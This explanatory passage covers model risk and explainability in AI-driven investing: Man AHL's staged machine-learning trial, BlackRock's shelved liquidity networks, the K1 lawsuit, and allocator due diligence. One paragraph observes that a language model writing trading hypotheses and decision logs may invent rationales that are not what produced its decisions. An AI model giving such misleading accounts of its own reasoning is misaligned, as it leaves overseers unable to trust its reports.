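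The Prudential Regulation Authority also asks firms to consider how interpretable and explainable a model is when they rate its complexity. Firms should scrutinise complex models more closely, so an opaque model requires extra work. The 2026 American text also treats complexity as a source of risk, but it mentions interpretability mainly as an alternative way to validate a model. The British regulator expects firms to validate bought-in models to the same standard as their own, which may be difficult if the vendor withholds the code.

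The sharpest difference is that a British firm must make a named senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing model risk, and regulators can take action against that person individually. The manager does not have to understand every model, but when a trading desk's reported risk halves overnight, the manager has a strong personal reason to ask for the old model's figure and a recalculation of the new one.

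## Machine-learning funds: Man AHL, BlackRock and the K1 lawsuit

Even the people who built a model may be unable to explain it to a senior manager. Man AHL, the quantitative arm of the London hedge-fund firm Man Group, faced this problem in 2012. It tested its machine-learning program for about two years before using it to trade small amounts of clients' money. In 2018 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, shelved two models that had done well in tests. A Hong Kong investor was far less cautious and put as much as $2.5 billion, mostly borrowed, into a system called K1 within a year of first hearing about it.

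### Man AHL's staged trial

AHL first researched machine learning in 2009, but none of that work reached its clients' portfolios, according to CFA Institute's *AI Pioneers in Investment Management* (2019). It tried a different method in 2012. Man usually moved its most promising ideas from testing to real money within weeks, but its engineers could not explain this program's trades. Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017) reports that this worried Luke Ellis, an executive who later ran the firm. He knew the program would eventually lose money, and he did not expect large clients to accept "I can't tell you why."

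AHL tested the program on past data and then on paper, recording trades without making them. It then traded the program for a year with Man's own money, according to *Quant hedge fund of the year*. A correction to *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence* (2016) specifies that this was seed capital reserved for research. In *The rise of machine learning*, AHL's chief scientist, Ledford (2017), dates the first use in client funds to early 2014. Nick Granger, a portfolio manager, gave the program a little of the money he managed and added more after each profitable stage. By late 2016 AHL had allocated hundreds of millions of dollars of client money to machine learning, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Beware* (2016).

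A year of live trading can show whether a model's results match its simulation, though it is too short to prove that the model makes money. If a model has an annual volatility of 10% and trading costs it 2 percentage points a year more than the simulation assumed, staff would need about 100 years of live returns to detect the shortfall with a t-statistic of 2. Subtracting each day's simulated return from the live return removes most of the noise. If the difference has an annual volatility of 1%, staff would reach the same t-statistic in one year, without needing to know why the model trades.

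AHL also limited the damage the program could do. Engineers capped its exposure, and a person examined unusual trades before they went to market. *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief* compares overseeing such algorithms to overseeing human portfolio managers, whom multi-manager funds also control mainly through limits. Unlike the algorithms, human managers can answer questions, although their answers may not always be truthful.

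How much risk a capped program adds depends on how closely its returns follow those of the fund's other strategies. Suppose the other strategies have a volatility of 9.5%, and the machine-learning program is capped at 3% volatility. If the two are uncorrelated, the program adds little risk, raising total volatility to just under 10%. If they move exactly together, the total is 12.5%. AHL's researchers therefore penalized strategies that resembled existing ones. But in 2017 the firm added machine-learning models to its main trend-following funds even though their output was highly correlated with the funds' existing momentum signals. A client of those funds had reason to ask whether AHL had reduced the older signals to make room for the new models.

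By 2015 the machine-learning program was producing about half the profits of one of Man's largest funds, AHL Dimension, while managing only a small share of its assets. Dimension returned 7.1% a year in the three years to September 2016, against 3.2% for the average hedge fund and 11% for the S&P 500. It was down 3.1% for 2016 at that point, while the average fund was up 4.2%. These figures are not strong evidence about the program, because most of Dimension's money was in other strategies and the program's share of one year's profits could easily be luck.

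### How Man's position has changed

Man's staff disagreed about how well they needed to understand the program. Granger told Bloomberg that he found it satisfying not to know why the program made certain trades, because it meant the technology was discovering something new. Ledford called the idea of a magic black box "unacceptable" in IBTimes UK's *Hedge fund firm Man AHL cuts through the noise around machine learning*. During the year it traded with its own money, AHL built diagnostic tools to see how the model behaved in different scenarios.

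The firm's public statements are now closer to Ledford's view than to Granger's. Gary Collier, its chief technology officer, said in a July 2026 interview that Man always wants to be able to explain why a trade happened. The Transcript Desk reproduces the interview in *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*. By the time of the interview, a human committee had approved 15 to 20 trading models that Man's AI agents had proposed, coded and tested.

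Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at Man Numeric, another of the group's quantitative units, describes the rules in AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. The system must state an economic hypothesis before it runs a backtest, and it cannot reverse the signal once the results are in. Developers read the code line by line. After a signal goes live, staff compare its performance with the research and the decay they expected.

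Under these rules, the trading signals are code that a person can read, so a reviewer can work out why a signal bought a particular stock, even though nobody can fully explain the language model that wrote the code. The hypothesis is weaker protection, because a language model can invent a rationale as easily as a person can, and it may already have learned which patterns worked during the test period. Fang also values the system's log of reasons for each decision, but the same model writes those reasons, and they may not be what produced the decision.

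### BlackRock's two shelved models

In November 2018 Stefano Pasquali, BlackRock's head of liquidity research, told a conference that the firm had decided not to use two neural networks. One forecast market trading volume and the other forecast redemption risk, the danger that many investors will withdraw from a fund at once. According to *BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models*, the networks beat other models in tests, but Pasquali's team could not explain their output to senior management. "The senior people want to see something they can understand," he said.

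In *BlackRock to use machine learning to gauge liquidity risk*, Pasquali had earlier given a good reason to try neural networks, describing liquidity as "highly non-linear". For example, selling twice as much of a bond may lower its price by four times as much. A simple model can miss such effects, and a forecast that managers understand is of little use to them if it is wrong.

Better forecasts also save money. Suppose a $10 billion fund keeps enough cash to cover its forecasting errors in 95% of months. It needs about $330 million if a simple model's errors have a standard deviation of 2% of the fund's assets, and about $250 million if a neural network's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5%. If investments earn 4 percentage points more than cash, the network saves the fund about $3.3 million a year.

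If the network fails to predict a panic and the fund has to sell $1 billion of assets at a 1% discount, it loses $10 million, which wipes out three years of those savings. At a 10% discount it loses $100 million, or thirty years' savings. BlackRock's choice therefore depended on how the networks would behave in a crisis, which ordinary tests reveal little about. Ten years of monthly data may include only two or three panics, and a large network can fit those by accident. *Can robots learn to manage risk?* argues that AI magnifies the danger of false patterns because its datasets are larger and its algorithms more complicated.

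Senior managers also have to act on the forecast. If a network's output is to hold 10% of a fund in cash and nobody can explain why, the managers may overrule it in a month when it is right.

AHL's approach would not have solved BlackRock's problem. A firm can learn something from a year's trial of a trading model with a little money, because the model produces a profit or loss every day, but it would learn very little from a year's trial of a redemption model unless investors happened to panic that year. BlackRock therefore had more reason to insist on an explanation. It could still have run the networks alongside simpler models and held enough cash for whichever forecast was worse. This would have given up the savings but protected the funds when the simpler model was too optimistic.

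JPMorgan made a similar decision about a neural network it had launched in 2019 to execute currency trades. It switched to less complex models that are easier to explain to clients, according to WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*. Explanation seems less necessary for trade execution, because a bank can measure the cost of every trade and compare two methods within weeks. The bank also cited problems with interpreting the data, which alone might have justified the change.

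### K1: what the investor was shown

Samathur Li Kin-kan first heard about K1 over lunch in Dubai in March 2017, when Raffaele Costa of the investment firm Tyndaris described a fund that would run entirely on artificial intelligence. K1, built by the Austrian company 42.cx, would scan news and social media to gauge investors' mood and predict the direction of US stock futures. Beardsworth and Kumar describe the court filings behind this account in *Can he be sued?*, a Bloomberg story that Financial Advisor also published.

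Over the following months Costa showed Li simulations with double-digit returns. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, whose lawyers read both sides' pleadings, reports in *AI-powered investments* (2019) that Tyndaris also said it had tested K1 extensively, both on past data and live. Trading for Li's company, VWM, began in December 2017. The account reached $2.5 billion, $250 million of it Li's cash and the rest borrowed from Citigroup.

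On the morning of 14 February 2018, the account bought $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures. US inflation then turned out higher than expected, and the index fell. A stop-loss order closed the position after a 1.4% drop, at a loss of $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. VWM, which had lost about $22 million in all, demanded that Tyndaris stop trading.

Li could have estimated this risk without knowing anything about K1. The position was six times his cash, so each 1% fall in the index cost him 6% of that cash. If the account buys at the start of the day, before any of the day's movement, the price will hit a 1.4% stop about one day in 38 at 10% annual volatility and about one day in four at 20%. Twelve losses like the one in February would have used up nearly all of his $250 million. That day's fall would not have triggered a 3% stop, but he would have lost $45 million if the index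 had kept falling and hit it.

### What each side claimed

Tyndaris sued VWM in the English High Court for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, about $23 million, on the grounds that it had invested because Tyndaris misrepresented K1's abilities. These were their main disagreements:

| Question | Li's side | Tyndaris's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did Costa exaggerate K1's abilities? | Yes, partly by linking its builders to the chess computer Deep Blue | No, and he never guaranteed a profit |
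| When would K1 trade? | At the best moments during the day | Once in the morning, with more signals as a later goal |
| Who would set the stop-loss? | K1, every day, from factors such as volatility | People |
| Was the testing thorough? | No | Yes |

Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, told reporters that K1 only produced signals about investors' mood and could not set a stop-loss, and that Tyndaris decided how to act on the signals. None of his advisers had worked on Deep Blue. One, who had developed a Soviet chess program in the 1960s, told Bloomberg he had given only general advice and had not worked on K1. Mattes had an interest in shifting responsibility to Tyndaris, and nobody cross-examined him.

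The case also raised the question of how closely Tyndaris should have supervised K1. VWM had wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias, but the dispute included whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager. A client can reasonably want both automated trading and prudent management, because a manager forbidden to override trades is still responsible for choosing sensible loss limits beforehand.

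The parties settled in May 2020, before trial, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025). So no court decided whether Costa had misled Li, whether the testing was adequate or who was supposed to set the stop-loss. Simmons & Simmons had doubted that a court would accept the defense that "the computer did it". In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a Singapore case about another trading program, the judge looked at what the programmer had known when writing the code, because the program was largely deterministic. That reasoning is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning after its programmers have finished writing it.

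Li could have settled most of these questions cheaply by trading a small amount first, as AHL did. At one-hundredth of the size, the February trade would have lost about $205,000, and he would still have learned that K1 traded once a day and that its stop-loss was fixed. He could also have asked for a written description of who set each limit. Simmons & Simmons recommend that managers produce such a document, covering the model, its data, its testing and the amount of human oversight.

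### What interpretability tools can tell an allocator

AHL's engineers had an interpretability tool, which Bloomberg calls an autopsy tool, for examining the program's decisions afterward. One such decision came in August 2015, when worries about China caused a sell-off. Although nobody had told it to buy after falls, the program bought after US markets had fallen about 3% and profited from the rebound.

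Matthew Sargaison, then AHL's co-chief executive, explained that a 2% fall during a six-month rise may be a chance to buy, while the same fall in a flat, noisy market may signal a further decline. Suppose a model has learned this and makes the following forecasts for the next month:

| | Market flat for six months | Market up for six months |
|---|---|---|
| No recent fall | 0% | +0.5% |
| Recent 2% fall | −1.0% | +1.5% |

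A popular tool, the Shapley value, divides a forecast among the model's inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one causes. For the +1.5% forecast in the bottom right, adding the fall first changes the forecast from 0% to −1%, while adding it second changes the forecast from +0.5% to +1.5%. The average of −1 and +1 is zero, so the tool gives the fall no credit and the six-month rise all of it. An allocator who saw only this result would conclude that recent falls do not matter to the model, even though adding the fall to the six-month rise triples the forecast.

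The four forecasts in the table are more informative than the Shapley values. Similarly, an allocator can choose a scenario, such as a 3% fall in stocks, and ask the manager to run the live model on it. If the fund's stock holdings rise from 20% of its capital to 60%, the allocator knows the fund will buy heavily into a falling market. The manager may refuse to run many scenarios because enough of them would reveal the signal.

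No such tool can show whether a pattern is real. If a researcher trained a network on random numbers, the tool would still rank the network's inputs. The ranking would correctly describe what the network had learned, even though what it had learned was useless. Explanations also go out of date. Tim Wong, AHL's chairman, said in the South China Morning Post's *Hedge funds embrace machine learning, but humans are still in charge* that a person can spend hours working through a model's steps, and by then the machine is doing something different.

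Quantitative managers still disagree about whether their models need explanations. Hedgeweek's *Quant veteran cautions against full AI control in hedge fund trading* reports that Lueck, who left AHL in the 1990s partly because its models were "black box" systems, opposes handing portfolio decisions entirely to algorithms. Cliff Asness, the founder of AQR, has described the industry as increasingly willing to "surrender" to machines. An explanation is most useful to an allocator when the fund loses money. If a manager says a model buys cheap stocks, and cheap stocks have just had a terrible year, the allocator can check whether the loss fits that explanation. Without an explanation, the allocator can only check whether the loss is within the expected range.

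### Judging the firm instead of the code

Marcus Storr, who chose hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, was wary of people selling AI funds. "We can't judge the codes," he told Bloomberg, so he judged a manager's setup and research capacity instead. This is sensible, but managers can easily exaggerate their research capacity. Li's lawyers say the K1 pitch relied on this kind of credential. An allocator should therefore contact the scientists a manager names and ask what they worked on.

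Allocators have since begun to ask about AI more systematically. Cambridge Associates' *Artificial Intelligence Usage Governance and Compliance* (2026) explains that operational due diligence now covers how managers use AI and whether their policies protect confidential information. An employee might expose such information by pasting a client's holdings into a public chatbot. But a manager with excellent chatbot rules could still trade on an untested model, so the allocator has to examine the model separately.

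The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a hedge-fund industry body, publishes standard questionnaires that allocators send to managers. In March 2025 it released a draft update to the 2019 edition and asked members for comments by September (AIMA, 2025). AIMA's *Fund of Hedge Funds* lists a separate questionnaire for models and systematic trading. Standard questions make managers easier to compare, but they also let managers prepare stock answers. An allocator that reads "a human reviews all unusual trades" should ask how many trades the reviewer stopped last year and ask to see one of them.

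Regulators' recent guidance also focuses on how firms manage their models. The European and UK regulators' concerns about rented algorithms, described earlier, apply to arrangements like K1, where one company built the system and another traded on it. But many hedge funds fall outside both the European rules and the US bank guidance, and the US guidance also excludes generative AI. An allocator that wants these protections therefore has to put them in its contract.

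### How AI funds have performed

The longest public record of AI hedge fund returns is an index of about a dozen funds compiled by the research firm Eurekahedge. It returned an average of 9.3% a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly beating the average hedge fund but often trailing the S&P 500. In the three years to 2018, such funds made less than half the return of the S&P 500.

The S&P 500 is a harsh benchmark for funds that try not to depend on the stock market. The fund index also has only twelve members, so a single fund that gains 60% while the rest gain 5% raises the average to 9.6%. Funds choose whether to report their returns to databases, and those that do badly may stop. The figures end before managers began building trading models with large language models, so they are of little use in judging the systems that allocators are now considering.

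Man's recent figures mostly measure activity. Its use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, rose 86-fold between January and July 2026. Collier gave the number of AI-proposed models that the committee had approved, but not their profits. An allocator could ask Man for the combined live return of all the approved models since approval, including any it later withdrew.

Judging the models together would take much less time than judging them one by one. Sixteen independent, equally weighted models, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, have a combined ratio of 2. Together they need one year to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, while each alone would need sixteen. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, they need about five and a half years. The allocator should therefore ask for the correlation as well as the return, especially since the same language model may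 have proposed them all.
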